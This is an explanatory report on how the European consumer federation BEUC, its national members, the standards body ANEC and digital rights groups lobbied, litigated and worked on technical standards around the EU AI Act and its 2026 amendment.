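# How BEUC works with national consumer groups, ANEC and digital rights organisations on AI policy

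## BEUC, its partners and the EU rules on AI

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is a federation of national consumer groups with a secretariat in Brussels. It represents consumers before the institutions of the European Union, and has taken positions on artificial intelligence since April 2021, when the European Commission proposed a general law on AI. BEUC does much of this work with others. Its members bring complaints and lawsuits in their own countries. ANEC, a sister organisation, represents consumers in the committees that write technical standards. Digital rights organisations such as EDRi and Access Now sign joint letters with BEUC and know more about surveillance and fundamental rights than most consumer groups.

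The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it less than two years later. BEUC and its partners had no vote on the Act or its amendment, but they could lobby, supply evidence, comment on technical drafts and, in some cases, sue.

### How BEUC works

Consumer groups from six countries founded BEUC in March 1962. The archival entry *Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs (BEUC)*, from the Historical Archives of the European Union, traces the founding to Sicco Mansholt, then a vice-president of the Commission, who wanted consumer organisations to take part in decisions on the Common Agricultural Policy.

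The network now has 42 members in 31 countries, according to BEUC's *Who we are*, and a staff of more than 50. Of those countries, 25 are EU member states, and the others are Albania, Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The network had 45 members until the end of 2025, and older letters and reports give that number. The Belgian, Italian and Spanish groups that belong to Euroconsumers, a federation that is in some ways a rival, left on 1 January 2026. In a joint statement (2025), BEUC and Euroconsumers attributed the split to "different strategies and organisational structures" and promised to cooperate where it suits both.

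BEUC's income in 2024 was €6.8 million. According to BEUC's *Financial Information*, 35.2% came from an EU operating grant, 29.9% from foundations, 27.6% from members' fees and 4.5% from EU-funded projects. BEUC takes no money from companies, but it gets about two fifths of its income from the EU, whose laws it seeks to influence, which is relevant to judging its independence. Foundations have paid for some of its work on AI. The Mercator Foundation funded a project with ANEC on AI standards from 2022 to 2024, and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, funded training in collective lawsuits.

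Members decide on priorities at a General Assembly that meets twice a year. Under the statutes of BEUC (2020), each full member has one vote on policy, whatever its size. Affiliate members may speak but not vote. On fees, elections, admissions and changes to the statutes, the number of votes depends on financial contributions. A full member that pays more than 5% of all contributions has five votes, one that pays between 1% and 5% has three, and the rest have one. A large contributor therefore has no extra votes on BEUC's AI policy, but it has more say over who sits on the Executive, the ten-seat board that puts policy objectives to the Assembly.

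Under the statutes, full members also commit in return to give feedback on BEUC's policy and back its campaigns, so national groups are expected to help promote common positions taken in Brussels. To help poorer groups take part, BEUC pays the costs of attending assemblies, expert groups and working groups for members whose yearly fee is below €2,000.

### Three national members

The BEUC members that matter most for AI policy are vzbv in Germany, Forbrukerrådet in Norway and UFC-Que Choisir in France. BEUC's *Executive* lists all three on the current Executive, which serves until 2029.

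vzbv (Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations) is itself an umbrella body. It brings together the consumer advice centres of Germany's 16 federal states and a number of other associations. It dates from 2000, according to vzbv's *Kurzprofil des Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverbands* (2025), and has had a Brussels office since 2012. Its funding comes through a federal ministry, under a decision of the German parliament.

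Forbrukerrådet, the Norwegian Consumer Council, also relies on public money. BEUC's statutes require full members to be able to act independently of public authorities, and a state-funded body can meet this condition if the state does not interfere in its work.

Norway is outside the EU but inside the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. EU market laws apply in Norway only after the EEA countries have added them to their agreement with the EU, which can take years. In a letter to Meta about AI training, for example, Forbrukerrådet (2025) invoked EU data protection and consumer law as well as the Digital Markets Act, but acknowledged in a footnote that the Act did not yet apply in Norway. Because Norway also has no minister in the Council and no members of the European Parliament, Forbrukerrådet can use BEUC to reach EU lawmakers.

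UFC-Que Choisir changed its name to Que Choisir Ensemble in early 2026, as one of its local branches announced in UFC-Que Choisir's *Bulletin trimestriel Mars 2026* (2026). Most of its work on AI appeared under the old name. It is France's largest consumer organisation, with 130 local associations and more than 120,000 members, and handles about 90,000 consumer complaints a year, according to BEUC's *Que Choisir Ensemble*. It tests products, publishes a monthly magazine and goes to court. A case it brought before the French competition authority ended in a €534 million fine for three mobile phone operators.

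Unlike an office in Brussels, national groups like these know their own ministers and regulators and hear from consumers daily, and some can test a product before they complain about it. But the German centres give advice and leave product testing to another body, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (VZBV)* by Consumers International, the global federation to which vzbv also belongs.

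They can also sue, mainly through representative actions, which are lawsuits that an approved body brings on behalf of many consumers under Directive (EU) 2020/1828. *Representative Actions*, a guide from ECC-Net, the EU's network of consumer advice centres, describes the usual course. Several consumers report the same problem with a trader. The approved body may first try to settle, and if that fails, it goes to court for all of them. If it wins or the trader settles, the consumers it represents can receive compensation or another remedy without having to bring their own cases.

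Each member state approves its own "qualified entities", and a group that wants to bring a representative action in another member state needs a cross-border designation. The European Commission's public list of these designations, *Cross-border Qualified Entities*, has 91 names. They include vzbv and BEUC itself, which is designated through Belgium, so the federation can bring claims as well as lobby. No French body is on the list, so Que Choisir Ensemble brings representative actions in France but cannot use the directive to bring one in another member state. Courts must accept a place on the list as proof of standing, although they may still examine whether a group's statutory purpose fits the case.

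The AI Act is one of the laws that these lawsuits can enforce. BEUC began to prepare for this early. Its *Annual report 2024* mentions an online training session on the AI Act as a basis for representative actions. The session was part of a programme for both consumer organisations and digital rights groups.

### ANEC and the digital rights groups

ANEC works on technical standards. EU product laws usually state what a product must achieve and leave the engineering detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Most companies will follow the standards because they would otherwise have to prove compliance some other way.

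This gives the people who draft AI standards a good deal of influence. ANEC points out in *Ongoing and past projects* that the Commission's proposal for the AI Act was vague on several concepts related to fundamental rights. For example, it did not define unwanted bias, so a standards committee would have to. Industry sends the vast majority of the experts who draft the standards.

ANEC has a right that neither BEUC nor its national members possess as such. It may send a representative to any committee or working group of CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies to which the Commission addressed its request for AI standards, and it may give an opinion on whether they should adopt a standard. It owes this to an EU mandate to represent consumers in standardisation, which makes it one of four organisations with such a position. (EU standardisation law names them in its Annex III, and people in the field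 call them "Annex III organisations".)

ANEC has had experts in the working groups of JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the AI standards. However, the national standards bodies make the final decisions. Partner organisations such as ANEC have no vote and attend mostly as observers. ANEC can submit technical contributions and comment on drafts, but it has to persuade the national bodies to accept its proposals. Consumer groups can also take part by joining their own country's standards body, which sends a delegation to Brussels. The Greek group KEPKA represents consumers in both BEUC and ANEC, so the two networks overlap at national level too.

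EDRi (European Digital Rights), founded in 2002, is a network of digital rights organisations with an office in Brussels. Access Now, founded in 2009, is an international organisation that defends the digital rights of people at risk and also lobbies in Brussels. Neither is a consumer group. They work on police use of facial recognition, mass data collection, border surveillance and the freedom to speak and organise online. This work matters for the AI Act because much of the Act concerns people who are not acting as consumers, such as someone a police camera identifies in a crowd or an asylum seeker whose application an algorithm has sorted. BEUC can add its name to demands on these issues, but EDRi and Access Now have the lawyers and analysts who specialise in them.

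Consumer groups have more experience with mass claims over prices and contracts, but some digital rights groups now have the same legal power to bring them. The Commission's list of qualified entities includes noyb, the Austrian privacy organisation known for its complaints against Meta, whose statutes cover consumer rights as well as privacy and data protection. Ireland's first three qualified entities were the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, noyb and Digital Rights Ireland, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Two more qualified entities on consumer-action list* (2026).

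### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act classifies AI systems by their purpose and how much harm they could do, and sets stricter duties for riskier ones. Most duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, and some fall on deployers, the companies and public bodies that use it.

The Act bans the riskiest practices outright. These include using AI systems that manipulate people into significant harm or harmfully exploit the weaknesses of children or disabled people. They also include social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools (except for medical and safety reasons), and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Police may not use live facial recognition in public spaces except for a few listed purposes, such as searching for a missing person. The 2026 amendment added a ban on systems that make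 child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

High-risk AI systems may go on the market only under strict conditions. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and make the system suitably accurate and secure. It must also carry out a conformity assessment before the sale. Harmonised standards will spell out these requirements.

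A system can become high-risk by two routes, and a good deal of the lobbying has been about who ends up on which.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, policing, migration and access to essential services. For consumers, the important entries are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A provider can avoid the high-risk classification if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but this exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

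An AI system also counts as high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety part of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to check the product before sale. A talking toy with a language model inside is therefore not high-risk merely because children use it.

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. AI in Section A products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, falls directly under the high-risk rules. For Section B products, which include cars and aircraft, the Act leaves AI mainly to product law, and its requirements take effect only as the EU writes them into that law. Moving a product out of the direct regime therefore removes obligations that would otherwise have applied at once. In 2026 the EU did this with machinery, and the Commission may now add health and safety requirements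 for AI under the machinery regulation instead, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most capable models as carrying "systemic risk", and presumes that this includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of these models must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with this chapter.

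Much of the AI that consumers encounter daily falls outside all of these categories. Users must be told that a shop's chatbot is a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled, but the AI Act imposes few or no duties on typical recommendation systems or personalised prices. Consumers have to rely on other laws there, mainly those on data protection and unfair commercial practices. This is one reason BEUC and its members have kept using those laws against AI products while lobbying on the AI Act.

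### From proposal to amendment

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Each first settles its own version of the Commission's proposal. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in closed talks, called a trilogue, to agree on a single text. Both institutions then vote on it formally. Outside groups cannot take part in the talks, and the working drafts are not normally public while they last. By that stage, lobbying mostly means urging negotiators to keep wording the groups favour that one side has already adopted. BEUC wrote recommendations for this phase of the AI Act.

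The AI Act and its amendment, the AI Omnibus, each went through a trilogue. The AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", delayed and narrowed parts of the Act before they began to apply. The Digital Omnibus on data is a separate proposal that would change the EU's data protection and ePrivacy rules.

- **April 2021:** the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **December 2023:** Parliament and Council negotiators reach a political deal.
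- **August 2024:** the AI Act enters into force. Its bans start to apply in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025.
- **November 2025:** the Commission proposes the AI Omnibus.
- **7 May 2026:** negotiators agree on the AI Omnibus.
- **29 June 2026:** the Council gives its final approval, and the AI Omnibus is law once the EU has published it.

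## National members: shared reports, parallel complaints and common demands

### One member's report and the calls of June 2023

A small consumer group can campaign on a new technology if a larger one has already done the research. BEUC's members worked this way in June 2023 with *Ghost in the machine* (2023), a report by the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet) on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Forbrukerrådet wrote it between February and May 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. The report was already partly a joint product before other groups campaigned on it, with contributions from BEUC, Miika Blinn of vzbv, Daniel Leufer of Access Now, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and academics from the University of Bergen.

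Some of the harms it covers are familiar consumer problems in a new form. A chatbot may give wrong medical advice, or use emotional language to make people feel guilty or pay for something. Scammers can produce convincing messages in bulk. Other harms are further from traditional consumer issues. Image generators sexualise women, particularly women of colour, far more often than men, and developers may train them on people's photos without their knowledge. Forbrukerrådet also included these systems' climate and water footprint and the exploitation of workers behind them.

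Part of the report deals with who is responsible for what. One company or research group may assemble the training data, another develop the basic model, a third adapt it and a fourth build it into a product. With an open model such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run on a reasonably powerful home computer, the original developer does not control what the model produces. A rule covering only the company that sells the final product would not address harms that arise earlier in this chain.

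Forbrukerrådet wanted new laws where existing ones fell short but, more urgently, it wanted authorities to enforce the laws they already had. Data protection, consumer, product safety and competition law already applied to generative AI, and the AI Act was still years from taking effect. Forbrukerrådet also asked for more money and expertise for the authorities and strict guidelines on generative AI in the public sector.

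On 20 June, the day the report came out, consumer groups asked their national authorities to open urgent investigations. BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) gives the number of countries as 14, but the correct figure is 13, because two of the 14 groups listed in its footnote are Greek. France would be a fourteenth, but the French group UFC-Que Choisir only published an article warning consumers. The list in the Norwegian Consumer Council's *New report* (2023) leaves out the Greek group KEPKA and adds the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which is not a consumer group. vzbv is on neither list, even though one of its staff had worked on the report.

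The June calls are hard to credit with any regulatory action, and it is unclear whether any authority opened a case because of them. Italy's data protection authority had already issued a decision on ChatGPT, which Forbrukerrådet discussed in the report. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had already set up a ChatGPT taskforce. BEUC had also written to consumer protection and safety authorities in April, so some of them had heard the request before.

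### Common demands on the AI Act

The report's influence is easier to trace inside the network. vzbv cited it a few weeks later in its *Recommendations to Improve the AI Act* (2023), a 15-page paper for the trilogue. vzbv argued in the paper that products built on a flawed model "inherit" the flaws, and that often only the model's developer can fix them.

BEUC sent the negotiators its own two-page letter, *AI Act* (2023), on 2 October. Both groups asked for the same five rights for consumers: to know when a company or public body is using a high-risk system on them, to get an explanation of the decision, to complain to an authority, to take an inactive authority to court, and to benefit from representative actions. They justified the right to complain in nearly the same words, as access to justice "if AI-associated risks materialise". This suggests that they shared drafts or worked from a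 common text, though it does not show who wrote it first.

vzbv went into more detail on insurance, social media and general-purpose models. BEUC concentrated on a few points and argued that the rules for generative AI should cover small companies as well as large ones, and everyday uses as well as high-risk ones. Otherwise, it warned, the Act would hardly regulate ChatGPT or companion chatbots such as Replika.

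The table compares seven demands with the AI Act the EU adopted in 2024. "Backed by" refers to the positions the Parliament and the Council took before vzbv and BEUC wrote.

| Demand | vzbv, July 2023 | BEUC letter, October 2023 | Backed by | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to complain to an authority | Yes | Yes | Parliament | Yes (Article 85) |
| Right to an explanation | Yes | Yes | Parliament | Yes, for most uses listed in Annex III (Article 86) |
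| Representative actions | Yes | Yes | Parliament | Yes (Article 110) |
| Life and health insurance as high-risk | Yes, for risk assessment and pricing | Not mentioned | Council; Parliament for eligibility decisions | Yes, for risk assessment and pricing |
| Court remedy against an inactive authority | Yes | Yes | Parliament | No |
| Recommender systems on very large platforms as high-risk | Yes | Not mentioned | Parliament | No |
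| Independent checks on general-purpose models | Yes, through independent experts | Not mentioned | Parliament, as one possible method | No duty on providers |

Four of the seven demands were included in the law, but the Parliament or the Council had already adopted all four. The two groups' 2023 papers cannot show whether earlier lobbying helped get them adopted.

The cases where vzbv disagreed with the Parliament are a better test. On insurance, vzbv preferred the Council's wording, which covered pricing, and that wording was adopted. But vzbv also wanted to delete the word "purposefully" from the Parliament's ban on manipulative techniques, because consumers can hardly ever prove what a company intended. The final text kept that word. It also kept the requirement that the manipulation lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, which vzbv considered impossible to prove.

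vzbv lost on credit scoring as well. It opposed an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, and pointed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which error-prone and discriminatory systems had harmed thousands of people. The Commission and the Council had no such exception in their texts, but the Parliament's version won. Nor could vzbv and BEUC stop the self-assessment exemption from high-risk status, which both the Parliament and the Council wanted in some form.

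The rights that survived are also limited. The explanation of a decision must cover the AI system's role and the decision's main elements, but not the input data, which vzbv had wanted included. Anyone may complain to an authority, but the Act gives complainants no way to sue if the authority does nothing, so they depend on national law. vzbv had asked for a court remedy for this reason, citing the weak enforcement of EU data protection law as an example. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, but the provider does not have to hire any.

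BEUC called the December 2023 political deal on the AI Act "underwhelming" in *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023). It welcomed the right to complain, collective redress, the ban on social scoring and the high-risk status of insurance. Its main complaint was that the Act left AI-powered toys and virtual assistants "basically unregulated" and did not require independent audits of the models behind systems like ChatGPT. It also regretted that companies could still use emotion recognition on consumers, although the Act classes such systems as high-risk, which BEUC had requested in October as a fallback.

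### Meta's use of posts to train AI

BEUC wanted authorities to fill these gaps with existing laws. Its members and their allies tried this approach against Meta, which wanted to train its AI on what users had posted on Facebook and Instagram.

The dispute was mainly about the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. A company may use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", it needs the data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Meta relied on this rule and let users opt out. The consumer groups wanted it to ask for consent first.

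The first round of complaints was in June 2024. Forbrukerrådet (the Norwegian Consumer Council) and noyb filed a complaint, written by noyb, with the Norwegian data protection authority, as the Council announced in *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024). noyb also filed in ten other countries. Meta soon paused its plan to train AI on personal content at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. The law firm Freshfields (2025) describes this as a voluntary postponement after feedback from regulators. The complaints may well have contributed, but the only evidence is the timing.

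In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on adults' public posts and comments and on people's interactions with its AI. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia and a member of vzbv, sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 30 April, and noyb publicly supported it. On 12 May the centre asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction.

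noyb sent its own cease-and-desist letter two days later and threatened to use its powers as a qualified entity. It argued that Meta did not need everyone's data, because even if only 10% of users agreed, that would be enough to learn European languages. An injunction, in noyb's view, could force Meta to delete a model it had trained unlawfully. noyb also calculated that €500 in damages for each of about 400 million European users would come to €200 billion. This was a figure for putting pressure on Meta, since no court had awarded any of it.

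In a letter to Meta on 22 May, Forbrukerrådet complained that the company had not published the balancing of interests that the GDPR requires, and that people who had posted years earlier could not have expected their posts to end up in an AI model. Meta had set 27 May as the deadline for opting out, although the GDPR allows people to object at any time. People without an account could not opt out at all, even if they or their children appeared in someone else's photos. Forbrukerrådet also complained about WhatsApp, where Meta called its AI assistant "optional" but made it very difficult to remove.

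It is unclear how many other BEUC members wrote to Meta. Forbrukerrådet wrote in its letter that others in the network had shared their legal analysis, but it named only noyb and Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which belongs to the network through vzbv.

The Cologne court refused the injunction on 23 May. According to *Urgent decision*, from the German technology news site heise, the judges made only a preliminary and summary examination, as is normal in urgent proceedings. They accepted that training AI was a legitimate purpose and that Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive way to achieve it. They gave priority to Meta's interests, partly because users had known about the plan since 2024 and could object.

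According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the written reasons, Meta persuaded the court that it had considered alternatives such as synthetic data. It had removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and it used only public posts. The court also held that users could expect AI training on anything they posted after 26 June 2024, by which time Meta had told them of its plans. Taylor Wessing considers the ruling helpful to companies but not a "free pass", because each company must still show that it needs the data.

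The consumer centre had also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. The court found no violation because it read the rule as covering only the targeted combination of data about the same user, whereas Meta was putting data from Facebook and Instagram into one large training set.

*AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) criticises nearly every part of this reasoning. Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen-Nürnberg, objects that the court read the Digital Markets Act more narrowly than its wording. The judges also allowed Meta to process sensitive data, such as health information, on the basis of a legitimate interest, which the GDPR does not provide for with such data. And they weighed the risks to users without discussing that Meta was training a general-purpose model, Llama. It is hard to see how the court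 could judge those risks, even in a quick examination, if it did not know what the model was for.

Pesch also questions the evidence. The court relied on informal statements from a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had issued the night before the hearing, without citing any provision of the GDPR. According to two people who attended the hearing, the judges said there that Meta's plan clearly violated the Digital Markets Act, then decided the opposite the next day. This part of the account is weaker than the legal criticism, because one of the two people was involved on the consumer centre's side and the official minutes leave out what the judges said.

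Because of the defeat, the consumer groups also lost some help from a regulator. Hamburg's data protection authority had announced at the hearing that it would start an urgent procedure against the training, but it dropped the plan after the ruling, saying that it wanted a consistent European position. Meta began training on 27 May, as planned.

The ruling settled only the urgent application. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, pointed out in *Meta AI* (2025) that an interim injunction requires much more proof than an ordinary case, so the consumer centre could still win a full trial. But the next suits came from SOMI, a Dutch foundation. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig dismissed SOMI's request for an urgent ban because SOMI had known of the plan since April and had waited too long. MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) reports that SOMI then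 brought a collective action for damages in Germany over both Meta's AI training and the "addictive design" of its chatbot.

BEUC's *From collective harm to redress* (2026), a newsletter on that summer's collective lawsuits, includes actions by BEUC members over Netflix prices, defective airbags and Ryanair fees, but none over AI training. But the German consumer centres won a case about a chatbot. vzbv's *Urteil*, dated 15 October 2026, reports that the Cologne Regional Court ruled against Snapchat for unlawfully using minors' data from its AI chatbot for advertising. The case did not require the AI Act or a joint action by BEUC's members.

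### UFC-Que Choisir's part

UFC-Que Choisir has little recorded joint work with BEUC on AI for an organisation of its size. Its clearest contribution came before the Commission proposed the AI Act. BEUC's *Survey* (2020) lists it and vzbv among the nine members that asked consumers about AI in November and December 2019.

The survey put 22 questions to about 1,500 people in each of five countries, including France, and to just over 1,000 in each of the other four. BEUC's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that fewer than one in five people felt that existing rules protected them from harm by AI. In the group of countries including France and Germany, 52% agreed that companies were using AI to manipulate consumers' decisions, and 66% wanted a right to refuse automated decisions.

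Agreement was higher in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, at 64% and 77%. But respondents to the postal questionnaire in those countries could not answer "no opinion", which may partly explain the difference. BEUC therefore reported the two groups separately.

BEUC used the survey results to argue that the EU needed new rules on AI, which the Commission was already preparing. Repeating the survey with the same partners would be difficult because the Belgian group that analysed the data is one of those that have left BEUC.

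After the survey, UFC-Que Choisir's main visible contribution was an article supporting the June 2023 calls. Forbrukerrådet did not name UFC-Que Choisir among the groups acting against Meta's AI training in 2025. However, BEUC (2026) lists it among the members that joined BEUC's separate work against Meta over how the company obtains consent for personalised advertising.

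## ANEC and the technical standards for the AI Act

BEUC's national members can campaign on the AI Act and sue under it, but the engineering detail comes from JTC 21, the standards committee in which ANEC represents consumers. BEUC has no seat on the committee, so it lobbies with ANEC for better rules on how the EU makes standards.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the Commission. The Commission made its request for AI in May 2023, before the AI Act was law, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that matches the final text. The request covers the core duties for high-risk systems, including data quality, human oversight and accuracy. JTC 21's working groups then draft the standards, anyone may comment in a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies vote. Companies that follow a standard published by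 CEN and CENELEC get a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has checked the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to get that far. It covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a provider needs in order to comply. It applies to all sectors, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The table shows what ANEC can do at each step and when EN 18286 reached it. The enquiry date comes from Longterm Wiki's summary of a Commission page, the voting date from the online standards catalogue iTeh, and the citation date from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

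| Step | Who decides | What ANEC can do | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | Give its view when the Commission consults it | May 2023, replaced in 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21, by consensus | Attend, propose text, comment; no vote | Until autumn 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | Comment, as anyone may | Opened 30 October 2025 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Give an opinion; no vote | Closed 11 June 2026 |
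| Assessment | Commission | Lobby the Commission; no vote | Summer and autumn 2026 |
| Citation | Commission | Lobby the Commission; no vote | 14 October 2026 |

The national bodies could have approved EN 18286 even if ANEC had objected. ANEC also cannot formally challenge a standard after citation. Only the European Parliament and the member states can, so ANEC would have to persuade Parliament or a member state to act. After a challenge, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

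The European Commission looks at the drafts while they are still being written. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law to the experts but do not write the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the structure and how the standards fitted together.

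The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, as a way for companies to meet the Act's duty on quality management. It found the standard's concept of risk and overall purpose too different from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard, EN 18286.

### "Unwanted bias"

EN 18286 deals with a company's procedures. Some of the other standards involve harder questions, and ANEC's usual example is bias. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The final text does not define bias or set a limit on how much is acceptable.

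Suppose a bank uses an AI system to choose among loan applicants. In one group, 80 of every 100 applicants would repay, and in another only 60 would. A perfectly accurate system would approve 80 people from the first group and 60 from the second. To make the approval rates equal, the bank would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would not. More precise measurement would not settle whether the original gap is "unwanted", because that is a question of fairness and discrimination law.

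ANEC wrote a paper on this problem with EDRi and the European Disability Forum, EDRi's *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, while the Act was still under negotiation. The three groups wanted to limit the standards to technical performance, documentation and procedures, and gave the rule on bias as an example of where a standards body might end up interpreting fundamental rights. On their view, a standard could tell the bank how to measure approval and error rates for each group, but lawmakers would have to decide which differences were unacceptable. (ANEC had also helped draft a wider civil society statement on the Act in 2021.)

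The case for leaving such detail to standards is still fairly strong. Engineers who build AI systems know which tests work, and a committee can revise a standard without reopening the law. Companies get legal certainty, which matters most to small firms that cannot afford to work out their own way of proving compliance. ANEC and BEUC's *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024) accepts that standards make products safer, easier to use and sometimes cheaper, and counts more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades.

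The Commission can also refuse to cite a bad standard, but this safeguard is weakest where the law is vague. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it checks whether a standard matches the law and, if so, may not interfere with the standard's technical content. If the Act does not say what counts as bias, several different definitions could pass this check.

Under the Commission's own checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. It is hard to see how a standard on bias could fully do both. The AI Act allows the Commission to write the technical rules itself instead, as "common specifications", but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

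### Who sits in JTC 21

ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and co-chairs the committee's task group on inclusiveness with the European Trade Union Confederation. The EU gives ANEC operating grants averaging €1.37 million a year for its standards work, of which AI is only a part.

Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, has the same legal status as ANEC and no vote, but it chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has no comparable post in the drafting groups, at least according to the Commission's account.

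To bring in more people, ANEC set up a task force in 2025 of nine consumer experts from Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, funded by the European AI & Society Fund. The experts trained in Brussels in April, met staff from the AI Office, and were to work on the standards at both European level and national level, which matters because the national bodies have the votes. The task force is small compared with JTC 21. Around 200 people registered for the committee's plenary in Copenhagen that November, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

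ANEC also produced a checklist for civil society groups to use in the public enquiries to test draft standards against fundamental rights. It held a training session on the subject on 3 October 2025, less than four weeks before the enquiry on EN 18286 opened. There is no public evidence of how many groups used the checklist or whether their comments changed anything.

In its account of its AI projects, ANEC does not name any passage in a standard that changed because of its work. It may well have had some influence, but outsiders cannot check this by comparing successive drafts with the comments on them, because CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential.

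Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, took up this lack of transparency. It published a report on AI standard-setting in January 2025. That July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, that the process was still "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The complaint was against the Commission because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The group wanted the Commission to have the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes published, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

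ANEC has long maintained that industry sends the vast majority of JTC 21's experts. The Commission replied that the results of a questionnaire the inclusiveness task group launched in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

That figure is not strong evidence against ANEC's claim, because it combines four very different groups and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. Even an accurate headcount would not show who writes most of the text.

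The Commission also defended the role of industry on principle. Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical expertise. This is a good argument for letting those companies take part, but it doesn't justify withholding their names. The Commission also argued that publishing minutes and drafts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

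The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she asked for a meeting about how the Commission could legally require more transparency. The EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards in 2024, but had not decided whether this also applied to minutes and lists of participants.

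The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still made several suggestions for more transparency and encouraged the Commission to use the means it had. She therefore supported Corporate Europe Observatory to some extent on openness but did not uphold its main charge. ANEC was not the complainant, but the Commission had cited ANEC's activity in JTC 21 when the Ombudsman asked about civil society's participation.

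### Should the law wait for the standards?

The standards fell behind schedule early. CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to adopt them, according to a timeline published by the Council of the EU. The 2025 request moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month the AI Act's main high-risk rules were due to apply. Even if the committee had met that deadline, companies would have had no time to adapt, and the Commission would still have had to assess the standards.

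In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The group was to consist of experts who were already active, which left little room for newcomers.

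Companies that wanted the high-risk rules postponed argued that they could not sensibly comply before they knew what the standards required. A company might redesign a product and its testing, and then find a few months later that the standard required something else.

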